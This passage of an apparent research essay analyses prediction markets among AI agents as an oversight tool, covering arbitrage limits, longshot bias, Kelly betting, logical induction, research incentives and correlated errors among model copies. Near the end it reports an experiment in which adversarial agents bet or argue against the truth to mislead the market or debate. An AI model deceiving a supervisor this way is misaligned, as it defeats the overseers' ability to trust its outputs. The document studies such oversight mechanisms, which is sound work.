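Other companies with the same structure had similar gaps. De Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal, in *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies*, found that the average gap ranged from about 4% to almost 12% across pairs. Every pair's gap exceeded 15% at some point, and a few reached 40%. A trader could buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one, but nothing forced the prices to converge. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the risk of a wider gap deters traders who have limited capital or can't wait indefinitely.

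Event contracts that settle on an outside fact avoid this problem, because two contracts on the same fact must eventually pay the same. But self-resolving markets pay traders according to the final forecast, so two of them on the same question could end at 0.60 and 0.80, and each would pay its traders as though its own forecast were correct.

### Overpriced long shots on Kalshi

Prices on Kalshi are wrong in a consistent direction, even though traders can buy either side of an event contract and every contract has a closing date. Nobody can prove this from one contract, because an event with a 3% chance sometimes happens, but the pattern is clear across thousands.

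*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025, counting both sides of each trade. All came from the last ten days before a market closed. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Researchers call this pattern the favorite–longshot bias. Page and Clemen had attributed a similar bias on Intrade to the return traders give up while waiting for a payout, but at 5% a year, a ten-day wait costs only 0.14% of the stake.

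A small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. Buyers of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time lose 40% of their money on average, although the price is only two percentage points too high. Overall, events with higher prices were more likely to happen. The average distance between price and outcome also shrank each day as closing approached, and it shrank most on the last day, but the bias remained even then.

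The bias may be weakening. Bürgi and colleagues measured how much a contract's average profit rose with each extra cent of price, a figure that would be zero without bias. It was 0.048 cents in 2024 and 0.021 in the first months of 2025. However, it had fallen to 0.023 in 2022 before rising again, so one good period is weak evidence of a lasting improvement. The bias was only a little smaller in markets with more trading, at 0.045 cents in the least active fifth and 0.032 in the most active fifth.

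Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why traders haven't removed the bias:

- Most markets are too small to interest professional investors. Half of the contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total.
- The profits are risky. Traders who posted offers and bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation was 33%.
- Traders may not have known about the pattern before this research.

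The first two reasons would matter less to AI agents, which an operator can require to trade in small markets and train to ignore risk. But Bürgi and colleagues' model also suggests a cause that could affect AI agents. The model can reproduce the losses if traders' average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 5% seems to have a 9% chance. If all the agents in a market shared this slight bias, none of them would see an error to correct.

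Overpriced long shots are expensive to correct, even for an agent without the bias. Suppose the price of "this program has a flaw" is 0.10 and the agent knows the true probability is 0.02. In an LMSR market with b = 100, correcting the price costs 161 credits and gains 8.5 if the program is sound. The opposite correction, from 0.02 to 0.10, costs 8.5 credits and gains 161 if the program has a flaw. An agent with 100 credits could easily correct the underpriced contract but could lower the overpriced one only to 0.037.

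### Calibration by subject

Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 0.70 happen 70% of the time. Le measured this separately for six subjects by fitting a number, m, to the prices and outcomes. Ignoring any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", a price of p then corresponds to a true probability of

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

If m is 1, prices can be read directly as probabilities. If m is above 1, prices are too close to 0.50, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. The table uses Le's figures for Kalshi to convert a price of 0.70 into a probability at three times before settlement.

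| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Many of these figures are close to 70%, so taking the prices at face value would often work well. Politics is the exception at every distance in the table. Le found the same tendency on Polymarket, though weaker, and suggests that confident supporters of opposing candidates cancel out each other's bets. Weather prices had the opposite problem shortly before settlement, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast.

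The ranking of subjects is less certain than it looks in the table. Bürgi and colleagues also compared subjects on Kalshi and found that the bias in politics was among the smallest. They weighted every contract equally on each day and included prices as low as 1 cent. Le used individual trades, so busy markets counted for more, and excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents. Political contracts also differed greatly from one another in Le's data, so the average for politics depends on which contracts people traded most.

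AI agents' errors could also vary by subject, even though the agents may have no equivalent of political partisanship. A supervisor could correct for this with a formula like Le's, so that a price of 0.70 counts as 0.83 on a chemistry question but stays at 0.70 on an arithmetic question. Fitting the formula requires many settled questions in each subject, and these are hardest to obtain when nobody can check the answers, which is when the supervisor most needs help.

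### Linked contracts that contradict one another

Prices on related questions can also break the rules of probability. If a program has no flaws, it has no memory flaws, so "no flaws" should never cost more than "no memory flaws". If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their prices should add up to 1.

Displayed prices often fail the second test without offering anyone a profit. On May 7, 2025, Kalshi traders could pay 32 cents for "yes" or 72 cents for "no" on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. Someone who bought both would have paid $1.04 for a certain $1. As Bürgi and colleagues explain, the traders who post offers are each trying to get a good price, so the best offers on the two sides always cost more than $1 together. A patient trader could instead offer to buy "yes" at 28 cents and "no" at 68 cents. The trader would earn 4 cents, before fees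 of about 3 cents, if others accepted both offers, but could lose money if the price moved after only one was accepted.

Prices within one LMSR market always add up to 1, but separate markets can contradict each other. Suppose "no flaws" trades at 0.80 in one and "no memory flaws" at 0.70 in another, both with b = 100. An agent can bet against the first and for the second. At least one of the two bets must win:

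- If the program has no flaws, the second bet wins.
- If it has a memory flaw, the first bet wins.
- If it has only some other flaw, both win.

Buying about 27 contracts of each kind costs 25.6 credits and brings both prices to 0.753. If both markets settle properly, the agent is certain to gain at least 1.35 credits from this arbitrage. But the trade takes capital and the reward is small, so an agent that could earn 2% on 100 credits elsewhere in the same time might not bother.

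Instead of relying on agents for this, the operator could run one market on three outcomes: no flaws, a memory flaw, and only other flaws. The price of "no memory flaws" would then be the sum of the first and third prices, so it could never be lower than the price of "no flaws". The method becomes unwieldy as questions multiply, because 20 yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations of answers. Someone also has to notice that two questions are linked, which is easy in this example but can be hard for two claims in a long scientific argument.

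Removing a contradiction doesn't make the prices correct. If the program has a memory flaw, both prices should be near 0. After the arbitrage both are 0.753, and one of them has moved further from the truth.

### How much limits to arbitrage explain

The main argument against reading too much into proven violations is that they are rare. Mitchell and colleagues found fewer than 100 cases in 16 years, and most shares are cheap and easy to borrow. A defender of efficient markets could say that prices go badly wrong only in unusual cases where trading is difficult.

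Lamont and Thaler think this is too generous. Researchers can prove an error only when they have a second price to compare, so the number of proven errors is weak evidence of how many prices are wrong. Of their 18 companies, 12 showed no clear contradiction, but those prices could have been wrong too. They also argue that Palm's price should have been unusually easy to get right, since checking it took one multiplication.

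Better evidence on cause comes from an experiment by US regulators, who relaxed short-selling rules for a nearly random set of stocks. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied 11 anomalies, which are patterns in share returns that standard theory doesn't predict. The anomalies weakened among the selected stocks during the experiment, as one would expect if short-selling limits had been keeping traders from correcting wrong prices.

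Other results fit the theory less well. In *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, Brav, Heaton and Li compared stocks that are risky for arbitrageurs to hold with safer ones. Overpricing anomalies were stronger among the risky stocks, as the theory predicts, but underpricing anomalies were not. If risk deterred arbitrageurs in general, both kinds of anomaly should have been stronger among the risky stocks. Some of the supposed underpricing may therefore have another explanation, such as a fair reward for risk.

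Traders have to borrow an overpriced share to correct its price. The evidence is strongest for this constraint, but AI markets can remove it by selling "no" contracts. Palm and 3Com are therefore weaker evidence against AI markets than the size of the error suggests. The Kalshi results are more worrying because those errors lasted in markets where anyone could bet on either side and wait only a few days for the money.

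An operator can also create a version of the 3Com comparison by opening two markets on the same question, with different wording and different agents. If one price settles at 0.60 and the other at 0.85, the operator can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the answer. The test can't detect a mistake that both groups of agents make.

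## Whether money passes to the traders who are right

Buyers of long shots on Kalshi lose so much money that their influence on prices should eventually shrink. The selection premise is that inaccurate traders in general lose money and influence in this way, so that prices come to reflect the beliefs of accurate traders. Economists often credit the idea to Milton Friedman, as Dow and Gorton do, but Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say this is incorrect. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote a clear early version from the economist Paul Cootner, who wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight".

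Selection is attractive for oversight because nobody has to know in advance which agents are reliable. It could also work better among AI agents than among people, because a bettor who loses everything on Kalshi can deposit next month's wages, while an AI agent has only the credits that the operator gives it.

### Kelly bettors

The argument becomes exact if every trader is a Kelly bettor. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth, and over many bets this strategy makes wealth grow fastest. If the price is p and the bettor thinks "yes" has probability q, it stakes (q − p)/(1 − p) of its wealth on "yes" when q is above p, and (p − q)/p on "no" when q is below p.

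Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market where everyone bets this way and an auctioneer finds the price at which purchases and sales balance. That price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz found for logarithmic utility. The table shows one round with two traders who start with equal wealth, so the price is the simple average of their beliefs, 0.70.

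| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of wealth before the bet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stake | Two thirds of its wealth on "yes" | Two sevenths of its wealth on "no" |
| Share of wealth if the event happens | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Share of wealth if it doesn't | 0.17 | 0.83 |

In general, a trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the same factor. An observer who began with even odds on whether A or B had the right forecast would give A a probability of 0.64 after seeing the event happen. If the traders then bet on a second question with the same beliefs, the price will be 0.76 instead of 0.70.

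The price can become more accurate even if no trader learns anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. The price closely followed the frequency with which the event had happened so far, because money kept moving to the traders whose beliefs were nearest to that frequency.

### A bound on the market's losses

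The same mathematics allows a comparison between the price and the best individual trader. A forecast's log loss on a question is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.90 for an event that happens loses 0.11, and a forecast of 0.10 loses 2.30. Let L be the market price's total log loss over all questions, Lᵢ the total loss of trader i, and wᵢ the share of wealth with which that trader started. Multiplying the factors from every round gives the trader's final share as wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so

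L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

This bound holds for every trader and every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes and the forecasts. For a trader who starts with a thousandth of the wealth, ln(1/wᵢ) is about 6.9, so over 1,000 questions the market's average loss per question can exceed that trader's by at most 0.007.

Over ten questions, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.69 per question. A market that answered 0.50 every time would have that extra loss if the trader were certain and right, so the bound guarantees very little. It also limits only the total extra loss. Over 1,000 questions, the market could give the truth a probability of 0.10 on three of them, with the trader certain of the right answer each time, and stay within the bound. The market's accuracy on the other 997 would not help a supervisor who approved a dangerous plan because of one of those three prices.

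### Logical induction

Many oversight questions can be answered without new observations. For example, a program's code already determines whether it has a flaw, and an agent may be uncertain only because it hasn't had time to work out the answer. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from its axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a trading criterion for such cases.

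In this setting, a slow process publishes theorems each day, and a market maker sets a daily price for an event contract on every statement in a formal language. The traders are computer programs whose running time is at most polynomial in the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems published so far have not ruled out.

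Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever. A trader who buys one contract a day risks 0.50 each day until the proof appears, and from then on gains 0.50 a day for certain. Prices meet the logical induction criterion only if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains from a limited risk in this way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the criterion "gratifyingly strong" but also feasible, because for any source of theorems some computable procedure satisfies it.

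The procedure gives each trader on an ever-growing list a limited budget and a fixed weight, with smaller weights further down the list. It then combines their trades and looks for prices at which the combination makes almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader could buy "this statement's price is below 0.50" whenever the price was below 0.50 and sell it otherwise, and no price would balance the orders.

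Garrabrant and colleagues proved several results about any prices that meet the criterion:

- Each price settles down, because a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high.
- In the limit, provable statements cost 1, refutable ones cost 0, and all prices obey the rules of probability.
- If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, prices eventually anticipate the proofs. For example, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 by day n, possibly long before anyone could run the program to check.

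A trader can also contribute without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it buys ten contracts on one statement at 0.20 and ten on another at 0.30, and someone then proves that at least one of the two is true. The contracts cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10, even if no one ever proves either statement individually.

These results give almost no information about when the prices become reliable. No computable formula can give the time it takes for the price of a provable statement to rise above, say, 0.99 and stay there. If one existed, a computer could use it to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. A market that meets the criterion also still meets it if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the prices could be badly wrong for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their algorithm as "abysmal"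 and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. If a statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1.

Logical induction meets the conditions for selection because it has unlimited time, limits what each trader can lose, and eventually includes every efficient trader. An AI oversight market, by contrast, has a few agents and perhaps several hundred settled questions.

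### Too few settled questions

Money passes slowly to the more accurate traders when they are only slightly more accurate than the rest. Suppose one Kelly bettor knows the true probability of each event and everyone else always says 0.50. The table shows roughly how many questions the accurate trader typically needs before it owns half of all the wealth.

| True probability | Starting with a tenth of the wealth | Starting with a thousandth |
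|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 84 |
| 0.60 | 109 | 343 |
| 0.55 | 439 | 1,379 |

The 50 questions in the markets run by Begin and colleagues would be enough to shift money reliably to a much better forecaster, but not to a slightly better one. If the true probability is 0.60 for every question, an agent that always forecasts 0.60 has about a 23% chance of finishing with less money than a rival that starts with the same amount and always forecasts 0.50.

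The questions also have to be reasonably independent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π settles each cluster. A forecaster who sensibly gives each statement a probability of 0.50 may see a billion in a row turn out true. Similarly, if 200 questions about a program all depend on whether one library is safe, they provide little more evidence about the traders than one question would. But a market that settled them one after another would move money as if they were 200 separate tests.

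### Accurate traders who stake too much

A trader can be right more often than the market and still go broke. Suppose a trader picks the correct side 60% of the time when both sides cost 0.50. The Kelly stake is then 20% of its bankroll. The table shows what happens to 100 credits over 100 questions, ignoring the trader's effect on the price.

| Stake on each question | Bankroll after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average bankroll over all possible results |
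|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 40% | 78 | 220,000 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 8.4 million |

Larger stakes always raise the average, but at 60% the average comes from a few very lucky runs, and the typical agent loses almost everything. A developer who trains agents to maximise expected profit would be training them towards the strategy in the bottom row. Similarly, in Dutta and Radner's model of companies, which Blume and Easley describe in their survey, the policy that maximises expected profit differs from the one that gives a company the best chance of survival.

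Overconfidence can cause the same problem even under a rule that looks cautious. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, agents stake a fraction of their credits equal to their confidence minus the price. An agent that reports 0.95 but is right only 60% of the time would therefore stake 45% at a price of 0.50. If it started with 100 credits, it would have about 44 after 30 wins and 20 losses, compared with 274 if it had staked 20% each time. The market would gradually stop giving weight to its choices, even though they contain useful information.

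In the short run, reckless traders can also get rich. Suppose 100 agents start with 100 credits each, guess at random, and stake everything they have on each question at a price of 0.50. After five questions, about three of them will have 3,200 credits each and the rest will have nothing. An accurate agent that started with the same amount, staked 20% each time and won all five bets would have only 249. The price on the sixth question would therefore mostly reflect the three lucky agents' guesses. They would almost certainly lose everything within ten more questions, but a supervisor may need a reliable answer before then.

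Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor eventually overtakes any trader whose forecasts are no better than its own. But if a trader with better forecasts stakes badly, the Kelly bettor may take its money, and the price can become less accurate. They suggest making Kelly betting an explicit option in the market. An AI agent would then report only a probability, and the operator's software would calculate the stake. This would prevent reckless staking, but the software would still stake too much for an overconfident agent, because it calculates the stake from the probability the agent reports.

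### Accurate traders who keep too little

Economists have also studied traders who regularly spend part of their wealth. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) recounts Blume and Easley's 1992 finding that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth end up with everything, but if nobody follows that rule, inaccurate traders may survive. Sandroni instead let traders choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient traders, the accurate ones drove out the others.

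*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. Only beliefs and patience decide who survives in these markets. Traders don't have to be Kelly bettors, but they must plan ahead and avoid ruin, which the agent staking 60% does not do. Among traders who learn from experience, the market favours those whose initial beliefs allow for the truth, especially if they have fewer possibilities to rule out.

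In the simplest case, where the same kind of event repeats independently and beliefs are fixed, each trader has a survival index:

ln β − D

Here β measures the trader's patience. With logarithmic utility, it is also the fraction of wealth the trader keeps in each period. D is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the trader's belief and the truth, the average extra log loss the belief causes. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses all its wealth.

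Patience can therefore outweigh accuracy. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70. One trader believes 0.70 and keeps 95% of its wealth each period, while another believes 0.60 and keeps 98%. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.042 respectively, so the second trader eventually holds all the wealth and the price settles at 0.60. An AI agent could be in the first trader's position if it paid for tests out of its own bankroll while a less careful rival spent little.

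Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't bet on some outcomes, money may not pass to the traders who are right, even if all traders are equally patient. Overoptimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that better-informed traders prefer to spend their money now, and the better-informed traders then save so little that they are eventually driven out of the market. AI agents can't spend their credits this way if the credits have no use outside the market, so this failure is less of a concern for them.

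### Skill in one subject and influence in another

A trader uses a single bankroll for every subject, so money it earns on arithmetic also gives it more influence over security prices. This makes those prices more accurate if the best arithmetic checker is also the best at finding security flaws, but it can make them much less accurate if the two skills belong to different agents.

Suppose two agents that bet by the Kelly rule start with equal wealth and bet on 40 easy arithmetic questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 each time, and the second gives it 0.90. This small difference compounds, and the first agent ends up with 90% of the wealth. They then bet on whether a program is secure. The first agent puts the probability at 0.90, while the second has found a flaw and puts it at 0.10. The market price is 0.82. With equal wealth it would have been 0.50, and the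 supervisor would at least have had a warning that the agents disagreed.

The log-loss bound holds throughout this example. Once an audit reveals the flaw, the market's total loss over the 41 questions is 4.34, between 4.32 for the second agent and 4.35 for the first. By total loss, the market did about as well as either agent, even though it got the only hard question wrong.

The audit also brings the second agent's share of the wealth back up to about half. One hard question of this kind moves as much money as 41 easy ones, so the long-run result depends on how often each kind settles. The security expert gains influence over time if the market settles 30 easy questions for every hard one, but eventually loses almost all of it if the market settles 50. Easy questions usually take fewer resources to settle, and an expert earns nothing from finding flaws in programs that nobody audits.

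A security expert that knows its limits can partly protect itself by not betting on arithmetic questions. Its bankroll then stays the same, but the arithmetic specialist can still win money from other agents and outweigh it on security questions.

The operator could instead give every agent a separate bankroll for each subject. The bound would then apply within each subject, so the market would perform nearly as well as the best agent in each one. But selection would start from scratch for each subject. With ten agents of equal wealth, the total allowance for extra loss is 2.3 if each agent has one bankroll and 13.8 if each has six. Each subject would also need enough settled questions of its own, and someone would have to decide which subject a question belongs to. A security question that depends on a subtle piece of arithmetic could reasonably be classed as either security or arithmetic.

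### When no trader is accurate

Selection can only favor beliefs that traders already hold. Blume and Easley show in *The Market Organism* that if no trader in their example is right, the price settles on the belief nearest to the truth and stays wrong. If an event has a true probability of 0.30 and the traders believe 0.60 and 0.90, the price settles at 0.60 however long they trade.

Selection can even make a correct price wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.40, and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.20 and 0.60. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at 0.40. But 0.60 is slightly closer to 0.40 by Kullback–Leibler distance (0.081 compared with 0.105), so the second trader gradually takes all the money and the price rises to 0.60.

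Averaging many opinions can work better than looking for the best one. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. Switching from that average to the forecasts of whoever had the best record so far could easily have made the result worse.

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows how a market can keep some of the benefit of averaging. If traders naively adjust their beliefs towards the price, the price can be more accurate than the most accurate trader. Betting only part of the Kelly stake has a similar effect. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that a trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of the trader's own belief (one fifth) and the market price (four fifths). In the example with beliefs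 of 0.20 and 0.60, once the price has risen close to 0.60, the trader who believes 0.20 would bet as if it believed 0.52. Because 0.52 is nearer the truth than the price is, that trader would start winning money back and pull the price down again.

Smaller stakes, however, make the price less stable. In simulations where every trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating instead of settling at the event's true frequency. It roughly tracked an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it. For the price to reach the true probability, the traders' errors also have to lie on both sides of it. If every trader puts the probability at 0.60 or higher when it is really 0.40, no division of wealth among them can bring the price below 0.60.

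## Finding the error: research costs and shared mistakes

However money moves between traders, at least one of them has to find the error first, which takes work. An agent may discover a security flaw only after reading a whole program, running tests and following up false leads, all of which use computing power. The discovery premise holds only if this work is profitable and some agent notices what the others miss.

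### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to obtain. If they did, any trader could do as well by reading the price as by paying for research, so nobody would do research. But the price would then contain no information, and a single trader who did the research could profit from it, so the market can't settle in either state.

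Their model has an asset that pays θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Uninformed traders try to infer θ from the price. They can't do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price could mean either good news or a short supply. Traders switch between paying for research and relying on the price until both do equally well. At that point, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

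(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures risk aversion and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price misses about 11% of the variation. If ac is 0.20, it misses 49%, and above about 0.35 nobody does any research. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", because the remaining errors pay for the research.

In this model, more noise leaves the price just as informative. The noise hides informed traders' orders better, which makes research more profitable, and the extra research exactly offsets the extra noise.

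The paradox is weaker in an LMSR market. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that each trader is too small to affect the price. An AI agent in an LMSR market can trade on its discovery before anyone else learns of it, so it gets paid even if its trade reveals everything it knows. The research is then worthwhile for the agent if the payment covers its cost.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the price of "this program has a flaw" is 0.05, which is the right probability given what everyone knows, and a thorough check would show for certain whether the program has one. An agent with plenty of credits can run the check and then move the price almost to 1 or 0. With b = 100, it gains about 300 credits if it finds a flaw and about 5 if it doesn't, so its expected profit is 19.9 credits. If the computing power costs the equivalent of 30 credits, the agent loses about 10 credits on average by checking.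 No agent that cares about profit will check, and the price will stay at 0.05 even if the program has a flaw.

The operator can change this by subsidising the market more heavily. At b = 200, the expected profit rises to 39.7 credits, which leaves the agent with 9.7 after paying for the check. The operator expects to lose the same 39.7 credits on each program.

In general, a perfect check has an expected trading profit of

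b × (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

where p is the probability of a flaw.

| Probability of a flaw | Expected profit at b = 100 | b needed to cover a 30-credit check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 | 43 |
| 0.20 | 50.0 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 151 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 536 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 3,794 |

The reward for looking for flaws shrinks as they become rarer, and it doesn't depend on how much harm a flaw would do. A supervisor who worries about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would have to provide a very large subsidy. The agents would also need much larger bankrolls, because at b = 3,794 an agent with 100 credits could raise the price of a flaw only from 0.001 to 0.027.

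Paying an agent 30 credits for each check would be cheaper than the subsidy at b = 200, but the agent would earn the fee even if it did the work carelessly. The operator could also plant known flaws. Planting one in about a sixth of programs would raise the overall probability of a flaw from 0.05 to 0.20 and make the check profitable at b = 100. The risk is that agents would become good at finding the kind of flaw that operators plant.

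### Why copies have little reason to trade

A larger subsidy doesn't necessarily lead more agents to contribute something new. The difficulty goes back to the no-trade theorem, proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982). The theorem applies to traders who agree on how to interpret new information and have no separate reason to trade, such as insurance. Private information can't lead them to trade if it is common knowledge that they all find the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

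Milgrom and Stokey give an example with two agents and five possible signals. Applied to a program check, the probabilities are:

| Test result | Flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent A can't tell result 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Agent B can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. They consider a bet at even odds, which A wins if there is a flaw and B wins if there isn't. The actual result is 3. A knows that the result is 3 or 4 and puts the probability of a flaw at two thirds. B knows that it is 2 or 3 and puts the probability of no flaw at two thirds. The bet therefore seems good to both of them.

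But B can recognise result 1, which makes a flaw likely, and would then refuse the bet. So if A knows that the result is 1 or 2 and B accepts, the result must be 2, and A should refuse. By the same reasoning, B should refuse after seeing "4 or 5". The bet can then go ahead only after result 3, when the chance of a flaw is exactly 50%. Neither side expects to gain at those odds, so even a slight dislike of risk would stop the bet.

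Copies of one AI model fit these assumptions unusually well, because they start with the same beliefs and interpret evidence the same way. The theorem doesn't apply to an LMSR market, because the operator is willing to lose money, but the operator pays only for changes to the price. Suppose ten copies all believe 0.80 and the price opens at 0.50, with b = 100. The first copy to trade expects to earn 19.3 credits by moving the price to 0.80, and the other nine then expect no profit from trading.

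This also discourages research. Suppose two copies are considering the 30-credit check at b = 200. If both run it, the first to trade expects to earn 39.7 credits and the other gets nothing, so each loses about 10 on average after paying for the check. If they can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to run the check with probability 0.49. Both then skip it 26% of the time, even though the subsidy is large enough to pay for one check. The operator could avoid this by assigning each check to a single agent.

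### Ten copies in one market

Begin and colleagues tested what happens when copies do trade. Their ten agents all used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, each with the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents traded in random order and could see the current prices.

The market chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. This difference is within the market figure's margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, so trading did not improve accuracy but may not have reduced it. The paper reports the same figure and margin for a market with nine honest agents and one adversary, so one of these entries may be a mistake. Two other runs with ten honest agents support the same conclusion, with accuracies of 68.0% and 70.4%.

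The agents tended to be wrong on the same questions. Begin and colleagues recorded whether each agent was right or wrong on each question and found an average correlation of 0.70 between two honest agents' errors. Far more often than independent errors would produce, all ten agents were right or all ten were wrong. Adding agents didn't help:

| Agents | Market accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of forecasters |
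|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | – | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.655 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.684 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.668 | 1.48 |

### The effective number of forecasters

The last column shows how many independent forecasters the group is equivalent to. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the calculation to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

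Suppose each of N forecasters has an error with variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms equal to v and N(N − 1) terms equal to rv. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average error = v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The average of M independent forecasters would have an error variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

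M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For ten agents with r = 0.70, M is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, which is 1.43, so even a thousand copies would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Repeated forecasts still help, because averaging cancels the random differences between runs, but it leaves the mistakes that the model makes every time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging up to five runs of one system made its probabilities much more accurate, and that going up to fifteen improved them slightly further. The formula predicts a similar pattern. With r = 0.70, averaging five runs removes 24% of the error variance, fifteen runs remove 28%, and no number of runs can remove more than 30%.

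### Preference training

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to training on human preferences. They compared models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
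| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The increases for Tulu 3 (0.24 for the smaller model and 0.28 for the larger) are the most reliable. The Princeton model was close to guessing before DPO, and guesses are less correlated.

These figures compare copies of the same model, so they partly measure how consistently a model gives the same answer. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also raises the correlation. For Llama, it was 0.54 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.85 at 0.3. The experiment is good evidence that DPO makes copies of one model behave more alike, but it doesn't show that DPO makes different companies' models share mistakes. DPO also made a single 70B model more accurate, so an operator who removed preference training to get more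 varied agents could end up with a worse market.

### Markets compared with debate

Begin and colleagues also had the agents debate. Each agent answered, read the others' reasoning and answered again. Some agents were adversaries, instructed to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
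| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when at least half the agents were honest, and the market was more accurate when most were adversaries. Begin and colleagues think misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them. With two honest agents, however, the debate results varied so much between trials that the market's advantage is uncertain.

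### Limits of the experiment

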